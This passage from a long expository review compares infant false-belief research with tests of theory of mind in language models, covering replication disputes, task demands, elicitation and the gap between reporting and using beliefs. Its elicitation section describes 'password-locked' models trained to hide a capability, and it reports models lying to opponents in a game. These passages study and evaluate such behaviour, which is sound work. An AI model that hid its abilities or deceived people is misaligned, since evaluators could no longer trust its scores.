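Third, a correlation depends on differences between children. Suppose all two-year-olds understand false beliefs equally well, but lapses in attention give each child an 80% chance of passing each test. If lapses on one test are unrelated to lapses on the other, about 64% of children will pass both tests, 32% will pass one and 4% will pass neither. Both findings will repeat well, but the correlation between the tests will be zero.

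Low correlations between infant tests mean that researchers cannot use one test to support their interpretation of another. They also make it risky to conclude from a single test that an individual infant does or doesn't understand belief. A finding can still be true when correlations are low, but repeating it successfully doesn't show that two tests measure the same ability.

### When does a changed procedure explain a failure?

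In 2018, Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate, who had each worked on one of the original studies, argued that most repeats had changed the original procedures, which could explain why the effects disappeared. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues answered that we do not yet know whether infants understand false beliefs, because so many laboratories, using different methods, had failed to reproduce the findings.

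Small changes in procedure can matter. Toddlers did better than chance on the story about Emma's apple only when they were given two suitable practice questions. If another laboratory had left out one of them and reported a failure, critics could fairly have objected.

This defence is testable if its supporters say which change mattered and predict that children will succeed without it. For example, the light and chime that signalled the actor's reach lasted two seconds in the 78-child experiment instead of one, so the children learned to expect the reach 3.75 seconds after the signal began rather than 2.75. Schuwerk and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their result but could not rule it out. The two-lab repeat used the original films, with the original timing, and also failed, so the timing difference is not a good explanation for the failures as a whole.

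The replication still differed from the original study in other ways. It used a new eye tracker and a bell instead of a phone, and Kampis and colleagues suggest that films that held toddlers' attention in 2006 might no longer do so 14 years later. Researchers could also test this last idea by making more engaging films. But if supporters find a new difference after every failed replication and never say which procedure should work, no result can count against their claim. Schuwerk and colleagues similarly argue that theories become unfalsifiable if their predictions no longer hold when the method changes slightly.

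The case for early belief understanding relies partly on infants having passed many tests with different objects, actors and methods. If a change as small as a slightly longer chime can explain a failed replication, it is surprising that the effect appeared with so many different procedures. Supporters can explain this by identifying the features that all the successful tests share, but they then need to show that adding those features makes a failed test work.

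Critics have to be just as specific, because a failed replication of one procedure is strong evidence against that procedure but much weaker evidence against other infant studies. The failures are more worrying together, because they come from several methods and laboratories, and each would have to be explained away differently.

### An experiment designed by both sides

ManyBabies 2 is an international project by researchers who ran the original studies, researchers who repeated them successfully and researchers who failed to. Baillargeon and Rakoczy, who took opposite sides in the 2018 exchange, are both authors. The collaborators agreed on the films, the predictions and the main analysis before collecting the data, so that neither side could blame the other for the design.

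Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report the project's first results in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. They tested whether people look ahead differently depending on whether someone knows where an object is. They started with this simpler difference instead of false beliefs because a test that can't detect it would be of little use in looking for an understanding of belief.

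The new films show a bear chasing a mouse. Each participant first sees the same kind of chase four times:

1. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of its two exits.
2. It comes out of one exit and hides in the box there, while the bear watches.
3. The bear enters the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds, while the eye tracker records which exit the participant looks at.
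4. The bear comes out on the mouse's side and knocks on the box.

In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear leaves briefly but comes back in time to see the move. In the ignorance condition, the bear leaves after the mouse enters the tunnel and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel and the film freezes.

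Participants who keep track of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit in the knowledge condition. This prediction holds even if people have expectations about what an ignorant bear will do. They might expect it to go to the wrong side, or might look at the mouse's side simply because the mouse is there. In either case, they should look at the mouse's exit less than when the bear knows where the mouse is.

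Forty-seven laboratories tested 809 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 803 adults. After exclusions, they analysed data from 521 toddlers and 703 adults. The demonstrations worked much better than the old films. Even in the last of the four, toddlers looked at the correct exit more often than expected by chance, so the researchers did not have to exclude those who looked the wrong way.

The main analysis used only the first test film that each participant saw. These are approximate averages from the study's statistical models:

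| Looks at the mouse's exit | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' first looks | 62% | 40% |
| Adults' looking time | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers' first looks | 57% | 69% |
| Toddlers' looking time | 56% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers had predicted. The toddlers did the opposite, looking at the mouse's exit more when the bear did not know where the mouse was. For looking time, the data were about 21 times more likely if the two conditions differed than if they did not. For first looks, they were only 2.4 times more likely, which is weak evidence. The toddlers therefore responded differently to the two films, but not in the way that tracking the bear's knowledge should produce.

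### Do toddlers lack the ability, or does the test hide it?

The data did not support some simple explanations for the toddlers' result. The researchers found no good evidence that older toddlers, or those who had done well in the demonstrations, showed the predicted pattern. They also found no convincing evidence that toddlers were just looking again where they had looked in the last demonstration.

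They suggest four other possibilities, one of which is timing. In the ignorance film, slightly more time passes between the mouse hiding in the first box and the final scene, so toddlers may have forgotten the first box and focused on the second. But memory should improve between 18 and 27 months, and the result did not clearly change with age.

The knowledge film may also have required too much attention, because toddlers had to follow the mouse while noticing what the bear could see. During the mouse's move, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about twice as often as toddlers did. Adults did this more when the bear was watching than when it was away, but toddlers showed no reliable difference. A toddler who never looks at the bear may not notice that it has seen the move. This fits the weak result in the knowledge condition but does not explain why toddlers looked at the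 mouse's exit more in the other condition.

A third explanation is that the ignorance film confused the toddlers. The bear's back remained visible after it left, so they had to work out that it could not see the mouse. They may have given up following the bear and looked where the mouse was. However, it is unclear why they would not have done this just as much in the knowledge condition.

Finally, the toddlers may have become bored with the knowledge film because it resembled the four demonstrations, while the ignorance film was new. Or they may have understood the ignorance film in a more complicated way than the researchers intended. If they thought the chase was a friendly game, they might have expected the mouse to help the ignorant bear by revealing its hiding place. They would then have looked at the mouse's exit because they knew that the bear was ignorant, so the look would be a sign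 of success in toddlers even though it is a sign of failure in adults.

The researchers thought of these explanations after seeing the results, so they call them speculation and leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the test fails to detect it. The large sample makes a chance result unlikely, but even a much larger one would not show whether the films measure what toddlers know about the bear. The test was also not as easy as it could have been, because the researchers kept the films complicated so that they could later compare them with matching films about true and false beliefs.

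There is some reason to suspect the test, because the two-year-olds in O'Neill's experiment with the toy on a high shelf did seem to respond to what a parent knew. But that experiment involved a familiar parent and something the child wanted, and children may not spontaneously track a cartoon bear's knowledge in the same way. The new result is good evidence against the claim that toddlers *reliably* track what somebody knows whenever they watch that person pursue a goal.

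The adults looked more at the wrong exit when the bear was merely ignorant. That would also be the correct place to look if the bear had a false belief, so researchers who use a false-belief film in the next stage will need to show that people distinguish a mistaken bear from an ignorant one.

For toddlers, the researchers propose simpler films in which the bear stays in place but sometimes has its view blocked, wears a blindfold or falls asleep, so toddlers wouldn't have to follow its comings and goings. They also suggest measuring looking time and pupil size after the bear acts, since reacting to an event may be easier than predicting it. The researchers could also make the two animals less cooperative to test whether toddlers expect the mouse to help. If toddlers then stopped looking at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant, that would support the richer explanation.

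## Can extra task demands hide what a language model can do?

Toddlers may have failed the ManyBabies 2 test because they did not track what the bear knew, or because the films were too complicated. Evaluators have to consider the same two explanations when a language model fails. A model can misread the instructions or give a good answer in a format the marking program rejects, though it does not get bored or have to point at a picture.

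*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea of task demands from developmental psychology to language models. Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would hurt less capable models most, just as they should hurt younger children most under the processing account. Wellman and colleagues had not found this pattern in children's false-belief scores.

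### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Hu and Frank tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Solving puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers |
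| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read the word's probability straight after the passage |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Answer a question about which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The first two rows compare production with forced choice. In the last two, the less demanding test is a direct probability measurement, with no question to answer. For example, the researchers compared the probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They calculated each sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its successive tokens. A model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable. To pass the more demanding version, it also has to interpret a question about grammar and answer "1" or "2".

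The 13 models came from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral) and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. None had received further training to follow instructions.

The gap between the two tests tended to be larger for smaller models. This trend was statistically reliable for digit patterns, last words and grammar, but not for the puzzles. The Pythia models were an exception, with a fairly constant gap on three of the four tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points in its training. On both tasks they tried, digit patterns and last words, the less demanding test detected the ability earlier.

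The digit patterns and puzzles are weaker evidence than they look, because a forced choice also raises *g*, the chance of passing without the ability. A model that picks at random between two answers is right half the time, while one that writes random digits is almost never right. The gap would therefore shrink as models improved, even if the weaker ones had no hidden ability. In the puzzles, small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave other, odd answers a higher probability than either. They could therefore pass a forced choice with an answer they would hardly ever write.

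The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% on both versions. If a small model scores well above 50% by direct measurement but about 50% when asked, the question is probably hiding an ability the model has.

Later work only partly supports this. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested six model families on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, before and after training to follow instructions. Among Gemma 3 models with this training, the gap in the seven languages with the most text online fell from 23 percentage points for the smallest model to 4 for the largest. In languages with very little text online, the gap was small at every size because the models did little better than guessing on either test, so they had little ability that extra demands could hide.

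In a newer family, the gap had reversed. These are average scores for three trained models, each the largest that Chen and Jumelet tested in its family:

| Model | Direct probability | Question about grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 79% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 76% | 82% |

Before its instruction training, Gemma 4 scored 86% by direct measurement and 84% on the question. The reversal therefore happened because the direct score fell, not because the model got better at answering questions. Chen and Jumelet measured the trained model's probabilities inside its chat format, where a bare sentence may be unusual. They could not identify the cause because developers do not publish the details of this training. Direct measurement suits a model that has only learned to continue text, but evaluators can't assume it is always the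 less demanding test, because a model trained to answer questions may do better when asked one.

Direct measurement may also miss an ability. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable sentences using only a model's internal activity. On syntax, the probe scored 97%, while the models scored 56% when asked. The researchers treat the probe's score as a better measure of competence, but a probe may find information that the model never uses when it writes.

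### A game of telling, asking and passing

None of these tasks is about anyone's beliefs. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a text game in which a player has to act on what others know and believe.

The model plays on a team of two against two opponents. All four start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, and they move objects between the containers, leave and come back. A player outside the room does not learn what happens inside. The game then announces which player will have to name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell a player what is in a container, ask a player, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point.

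Suppose that the model's teammate puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and an opponent then replaces the apple with a ball. If the teammate has to name what is in the bag, the model should tell them about the ball. If nobody has touched the apple, the model should pass, because the teammate will give the right answer anyway. Ackerman used four tasks of this kind:

| Task | When to tell or ask | When to pass |
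|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The model left while others stayed, so it should ask its teammate | The model stayed and knows the answer |
| Teammate's knowledge | The teammate missed a change | The teammate stayed and knows the answer |
| True or false belief | The teammate left and now has a false belief | The teammate left but still has a true belief |
| Teammate or opponent | The teammate needs information or can supply it | Only an opponent needs information or can supply it |

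Each model played 26 scenarios ten times. A model that always chose the same action in a task would score 50%. Ten people played each scenario once and did well on all four tasks. Ackerman recruited them from online groups concerned with AI alignment, so they are not typical of the public. He uses their results only to show that the game is clear and playable.

When models had to choose an action immediately, the most recent ones did as well as people at modelling others, but none did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. Ackerman concludes that models older than GPT-5 failed every task under these conditions. That seems too strong, since in his detailed results Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 90% on the teammate's-knowledge task.

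With written reasoning, even older models did well at modelling others, and the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. These results cover models up to the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 series, so newer ones may succeed without written reasoning.

Ackerman then checked whether the models that answered immediately had simply misunderstood the game. He kept the rules and points the same but replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The more capable models improved a great deal:

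| Task | Average score with the story | Average score with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53% | 92% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% |
| True or false belief | 64% | 97% |
| Teammate or opponent | 61% | 77% |

These models could therefore follow the rules and turn information about beliefs into a suitable action. They could also answer simple questions about the original stories, naming the teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time and correctly saying whether the teammate knew what was in the container 95% of the time. But they were right only 62% of the time when asked whether they themselves knew.

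The own-knowledge task has a flaw in its scoring. Suppose the model sees an apple go into the box and then leaves. If it asks its teammate, it will probably answer correctly and gain a point, but it loses half a point for asking. If it passes, it gains a full point whenever the apple is still there. Asking is therefore better only if the apple is more likely than not to be gone. A player who knew the apple might be gone could reasonably pass, and Ackerman would count that as a failure. He says he chose the point values arbitrarily.

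This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly when he asked whether they knew for certain, with no points at stake. They may have assumed that the story described everything that happened, as stories usually do. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning relied on this assumption, although the rules state that players do not hear about events they miss. The assumption might reflect a failure to take the player's perspective or a misunderstanding of the narration. Repeating the rule just before the question would help distinguish between the two.

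### Telling a demand from the ability

Harder stories usually have more events and more beliefs to follow, so we can't tell from a lower score which caused the trouble. Ackerman separated them. In one comparison, he added events without changing what the players knew or believed. In the other, he kept the number of events the same but made more of them change somebody's knowledge or belief. For instance, somebody might move an object while the teammate is away, which makes the teammate's belief false, and then move it back, which makes the belief true again.

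Extra events made little difference for models that answered immediately. On the task about a teammate's knowledge, 22 models averaged 68% with the original stories and 70% with the longer ones. But extra changes of belief lowered scores among the models that had succeeded at first. Restricting the comparison to those models makes sense because a model already scoring at chance can't do much worse.

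Extra events did not lower the models' scores, so the amount of reading was probably not the problem. The result suggests that the models were keeping track of something about the players' knowledge and beliefs, and that this became harder as the number of changes grew. Ackerman compares this difficulty to a limited working memory.

The drop might also occur because the object moves twice when a teammate's belief becomes false and then true again, which gives the model more relevant moves to follow. An extra event elsewhere in the room does not add this difficulty. Researchers could check this explanation by making the same moves while the teammate stays in the room and watches. If scores fell just as much, the difficulty would lie in following the object.

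Belief changes had a similar effect on models that used written reasoning, but extra events also hurt their performance. Ackerman suggests that the longer stories gave their reasoning more opportunities to become confused. Written reasoning can therefore remove one demand and add another, so evaluators need to measure performance separately with and without it.

### Is an unneeded "tell" like a child pointing at the marble?

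Without written reasoning, models tended to tell the answer to whoever was about to be asked, even if that player was an opponent or a teammate who was already right. In one story, the teammate sees an orange go into the bag, then leaves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell the teammate about the orange. With written reasoning, it worked out that the teammate had seen the orange, so it passed.

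This habit explains much of the 64% average across true and false beliefs. If the models told the teammate every time the belief was false, they must have held back in only about 29% of the cases where it was true. As with the Sally-Anne story, a test with only false beliefs would have missed the problem.

The errors resemble those of a three-year-old who points at the marble's real location. Both tasks require holding back an easy response that is often useful. Children need inhibitory control to do this.

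Inhibition is only an analogy when applied to models. Psychologists can measure inhibition separately in children and see whether it predicts false-belief scores. Ackerman had no such measure for models. Hu and Frank say it is unclear what in a model's computation would correspond to demands on memory, attention or inhibition.

Models averaged 97% when they read the list of beliefs, even though they still had to hold back a "tell". This is also evidence against a simple failure of inhibition. They more likely failed to work out the teammate's belief from the story, or failed to use it when choosing an action. Written reasoning does not show which, because it could help a model do both.

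A better test would include cases where telling is wrong for a reason unrelated to beliefs. For example, the rules could forbid telling anyone about a red container. If models told anyway, and the same models gave the most unneeded "tells" in the original game, a general problem with holding back would be a more reasonable explanation.

### When does failure mean that a model cannot do something?

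When a model fails a test, evaluators need to know whether it could have passed with different prompts, tools, examples or further training. Trying these methods is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training.

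Suppose a model with the ability being tested would still fail a badly prompted test 60% of the time, while a model without it would always fail. A failure is then only 1.7 times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. If careful elicitation cuts the 60% to 5%, that ratio rises to 20, and a failure becomes much better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must now make this effort. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their elicitation must be at least state-of-the-art and match what potential misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar commitment from one developer, which promises to fine-tune models and connect them to whatever tools work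 best. The reviewers wanted more detail about the resources the developer assumes misusers have.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. An evaluator can therefore show only that a model failed after a certain amount of effort, and should describe that effort.

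METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggests sorting failures by how easy they are to fix. If a bug cuts off the instructions or a model refuses to take part, evaluators should fix the problem and run the test again, or count the attempt as a success. If a model reasons badly or loses track of earlier information, evaluators should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but accept any failures that remain in the final test. METR calls these categories informed guesses that it has not tested experimentally.

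In Ackerman's game, a player can give up half a point to lie to an opponent who would otherwise answer correctly. Models that reasoned in writing did this more often than those that didn't, but the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models lied less than earlier ones. Ackerman suggests that developers may have trained them to be more honest. If so, a low score for deception would partly reflect what a model is inclined to do, and would be poor evidence that it can't work out what an opponent believes.

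Evaluators can also test how well their methods bring out a model's abilities. METR suggests trying the methods on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators cannot bring out the hidden ability without the password, their failure to find an ability in another model is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. Success is only partly reassuring, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model fails to use for other reasons.

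### When does help supply the answer?

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and help too much. Telling a model that Sally did not see the move might correct a misunderstanding of the story, but it also gives away some of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. In the formula, such help raises *g* as well as *s*, the chance that a model with the ability copes with the test.

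METR's rule is that evaluators may tell a model a fact that would be useful in every task, such as how the tools work. If the model needs a hint that is specific to one task, they should count that as a real failure. This is a sensible starting point, but a hint such as "Characters look where they last saw the object" can apply to every story in a false-belief test and still give away the answer.

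Worked examples are harder to judge because they can either clarify a task or teach a model a shortcut. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examined the n-back task, in which a subject sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter a certain number of steps earlier. When the task involved looking two or three steps back, the weakest model did not connect the instructions with the right kind of answer, even after seeing examples, so its poor scores may not reflect a weak memory. A middling model made the connection only with examples, and the strongest needed only the instructions. The examples seem to have clarified the task for the middling model. In a false-belief test, though, an example in which the character searches the old location could also teach a model to name the first location every time.

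The best check depends on what the help might have supplied:

| Help with a false-belief test | Step it might supply | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to reply in one word | Probably none | Confirm that wrong formats caused the earlier failures |
| A worked example | A habit of naming the first location | Add true-belief stories, where this habit fails |
| A list of who believes what | Working out the beliefs | Compare it with a list of events that leaves out the beliefs |
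| A prompt refined over many attempts | Features of particular test items | Use new items for the final score |

The last check is now standard advice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by a network of government AI institutes and similar bodies, recommends dividing a test's items into three sets: two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour, about 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It also recommends recording every change and its effect. Keeping the final items separate guards against a prompt that suits only the items used to develop it, but not against a shortcut that also works on new items.

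He and colleagues faced a similar problem with their probe, which might have learned to do the task by itself. They retrained it on random numbers instead of the model's internal activity. If it still did better than chance, they reduced its original score. For example, if the probe scored 60% with random numbers, they multiplied its original score by 0.8. Evaluators could similarly test a prompt by removing the story and keeping the hints. A model that still answers correctly must be getting the answer from the hints.

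Evaluators can also give the same help to models that are unlikely to have the ability. When Ackerman gave his list of beliefs to seven weaker models, six showed no consistent improvement, so the list did not make the game trivial. But it provided beliefs that the stronger models had failed to work out or use, so their higher scores show that they could choose a suitable action once they had this information, not that they could have worked it out from the story.

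## Do language models use the beliefs that they can report?

In the infant studies, children seemed to act on another person's belief long before they could answer a question about it. Language models often show the reverse pattern. A model correctly answers that a woman does not know a fact, then predicts that she will behave as if she did. Many of the infant findings failed to replicate, so the contrast is less clear, but evaluators now face a similar problem. They have to decide what to conclude when two tests of a supposedly single ability give conflicting results.

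### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one of them, Mary takes a can of Pringles from a supermarket shelf and goes to pay, but the chips inside are mouldy. Each story comes with three questions, and each question has two possible answers:

- Mental state: Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? (No.)
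- Behaviour: Will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Only the mental-state question asks the model to say what Mary knows. The other two are applied questions, which require the model to use that information. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model also has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can.

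Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including these five:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgement is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was not guessing. It usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, much as three-year-olds choose the box where the marble really is. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three models, and none of the models scored above 30%.

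Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's scores only to 62.8% on behaviour and 39.2% on judgement, because the model could still overlook what a character knew. In one story that it got wrong, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry about the snake and keep away, without considering whether the neighbour could know about it.

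When Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer to the mental-state question into the prompt as a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9% on behaviour questions and 84.1% on judgement questions, and GPT-4o's rose to 82.8% and 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state barely changed either model's accuracy, so the reminder apparently had to be about the particular person and fact.

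### A small model with a large gap

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that on the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B named the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. With a reminder, it predicted behaviour correctly 63.2% of the time, while its judgement score rose only from 26.2% to 34.0%.

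Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or it may have the relevant knowledge but not use it consistently. The improvement in predicting behaviour after a reminder suggests that the model can make at least part of the inference. But the reminder both draws attention to Mary's awareness and supplies an answer about it.

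*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Showing Jev the related question produced most of the improvement, while the effect of adding the predicted mental state varied between tasks. Jev's main difficulty therefore seems to be detecting that somebody's mental state matters. This may not be true of Llama, which is a different kind of model.

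Saxena and colleagues tested three small models, with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether frontier models have the same gap. GPT-5 does, although its gap on behaviour is about half the size of Llama's. The gap doesn't appear on simple false-belief questions. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container where a mistaken character should think an object was.

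Scores for models newer than GPT-5 (August 2025) are harder to interpret. Chung and colleagues report 49.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna and 67.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 891 SimpleToM questions, but they combine all three kinds of question in each score. If the kinds were equally common, a model could score about 50% by guessing on every question, or by getting every mental-state question right and three-quarters of the applied questions wrong.

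### Does a correct "no" show that the model understands Mary?

Every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact, so the correct answer to the mental-state question is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Gu and colleagues' results suggest this is a real concern. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models they tested, scored 91.8% on these questions, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to be so much better at working out what people know.

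Gu and colleagues left out stories with an aware character because a model can answer those from the facts alone, but this leaves SimpleToM without an equivalent of the true-belief control.

In the earlier formula, the whole gap could come from *g*, the chance of a correct answer without the ability. Suppose a model cannot work out what anybody knows, but answers "no" to 99% of the awareness questions and predicts 71% of the time that people will do the sensible thing and report the mouldy chips. It would score 99% on awareness and 29% on behaviour, which is almost exactly how Llama scored.

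If Llama answered "no" out of habit, the reminder would also be correct in every story. The reminder results therefore show that Llama can often infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary is unaware", but not that it inferred from the story that Mary is unaware. An evaluator could test for this habit by putting the chips in a clear bag with the mould plainly visible. A model with the habit would still say that Mary is unaware of the mould, and its own reminder would then mislead it about whether she will pay.

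Ackerman's game of telling, asking and passing gives better evidence of a real gap between reporting a belief and using it, because it included teammates who knew what was in the container. Models answered questions about those teammates well but still often chose the wrong action.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Games can also test whether a model uses the beliefs it reports. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. They asked each model to predict the partner's next move and, in a separate prompt, to choose its own.

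They measured play by regret, which is how much reward the player misses by not making the best choices:

regret per round = (best possible total reward − actual total reward) / number of rounds

A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
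|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion parameters) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 almost always correctly predicted that the partner would play rock again, but it did about as badly as a player choosing at random. In a version where Mixtral chose its moves by answering a question, its regret fell only from 0.88 to 0.64 when the researchers put its own prediction into the prompt. Those predictions were right 92% of the time, and acting on them would have cut its regret to 0.12.

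By contrast, the distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons in writing, played better than the counting program but predicted poorly. This success was fragile, because its regret rose to 0.91 when the partner's moves depended on earlier events in the game. Still, an evaluator who tested only its predictions would have underestimated how well it could respond to a predictable partner.

These are old models, and the game reveals little about beliefs, since simply counting moves is enough to predict a partner who always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues do not claim otherwise, as their definitions do not require a player to represent mental states. Their more useful point is about consistency. We assume that a person who expects rock will consider this when choosing a move. A language model may answer the two prompts in unrelated ways, so evaluators have to check whether its move takes its prediction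 into account.

### Making somebody believe something false

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave the model Anne's part in the Sally-Anne story. The model receives a list of goals, some of them about what people should believe, and has to achieve them by moving people and objects. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. One solution takes three steps:

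1. Bring Olivia into the break room along with the laptop, so that she sees it there.
2. Send her on to the cafeteria.
3. While she is away, take the laptop to reception.

The researchers placed 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. They tested six models and 40 people, and each person attempted 15 tasks. For the models, they also made a question version of every task, which told a story in which the same goals came true and asked about each part. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly.

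These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Subject | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

Most of the stronger models were much better at answering than at acting, but Slater and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for GPT-5 (*p* = 0.33). If we treat the tasks as independent, the data are compatible with GPT-5 being anywhere from about 2 points worse at acting than at answering to 8 points better.

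GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the human participants, but the comparison is rough. The models worked in text, while the participants used a drag-and-drop display because people in a text-only pilot had done unexpectedly badly. The participants were paid volunteers solving an unfamiliar puzzle, and some of their errors may have come from planning the moves rather than misjudging what Olivia would believe.

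GPT-5 has no clear gap on Slater and colleagues' task but a large one on SimpleToM, possibly because the goal in their task states exactly what Olivia should believe, whereas SimpleToM's question about whether Mary will pay does not mention her awareness. If GPT-5's main difficulty is noticing that a mental state matters, as Jev's seems to be, Slater and colleagues' task removes that difficulty. An evaluator could test this by giving GPT-5 a goal that depends on Olivia's belief without mentioning it, such as getting her to walk into the break room by herself.

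*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. Its agents share a simulated house, but each has private information and can send only a few messages, so they must work out what their partners need to know. The researchers scored whether the agents completed the task and separately asked each one what another agent knew. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, while a Gemini Pro model completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the more familiar gap, answering 34.2% of the questions correctly but completing 12.5% of the tasks.

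On a harder set, GPT-5.4 completed only 3.3% of the tasks but answered 44.2% of the questions correctly. The researchers generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that models had failed to complete. This selection lowers completion scores without necessarily lowering question scores, so it may exaggerate the gap between them. The standard set allows a fairer comparison.

### Four contrasts behind "implicit" and "explicit"

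Developmental psychology and AI evaluation use "explicit" and "implicit" for different distinctions. Developmental psychologists call a test explicit if it asks a direct question about a character, so all three SimpleToM questions are explicit by their definition. "Will Mary pay?" has the same form as "Where will Sally look?", but Gu and colleagues count it as implicit use of theory of mind.

AI researchers do not agree among themselves either. Gu and colleagues call predicting what somebody will do *applied* theory of mind, but Riemer and colleagues call it *literal* theory of mind and reserve *functional* for adapting one's own behaviour. The same score could therefore count as evidence that a model uses beliefs or only that it can report them, depending on whose terms an evaluator uses.

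Keeping four contrasts separate makes the question clearer. The one closest to the infant studies is whether anyone asks about the character. The infants are never questioned, and a model in the simulated house is questioned only after the task is over. Evaluators can also ask more or less directly. They can mention the person's belief in the prompt, ask only what she will do, or give the model a job in which her belief happens to matter.

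SimpleToM found a gap in language models between naming a belief and using it. Children's standard scores do not show this gap, since Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis found that questions about what a character thinks were as hard as questions about where the character will look.

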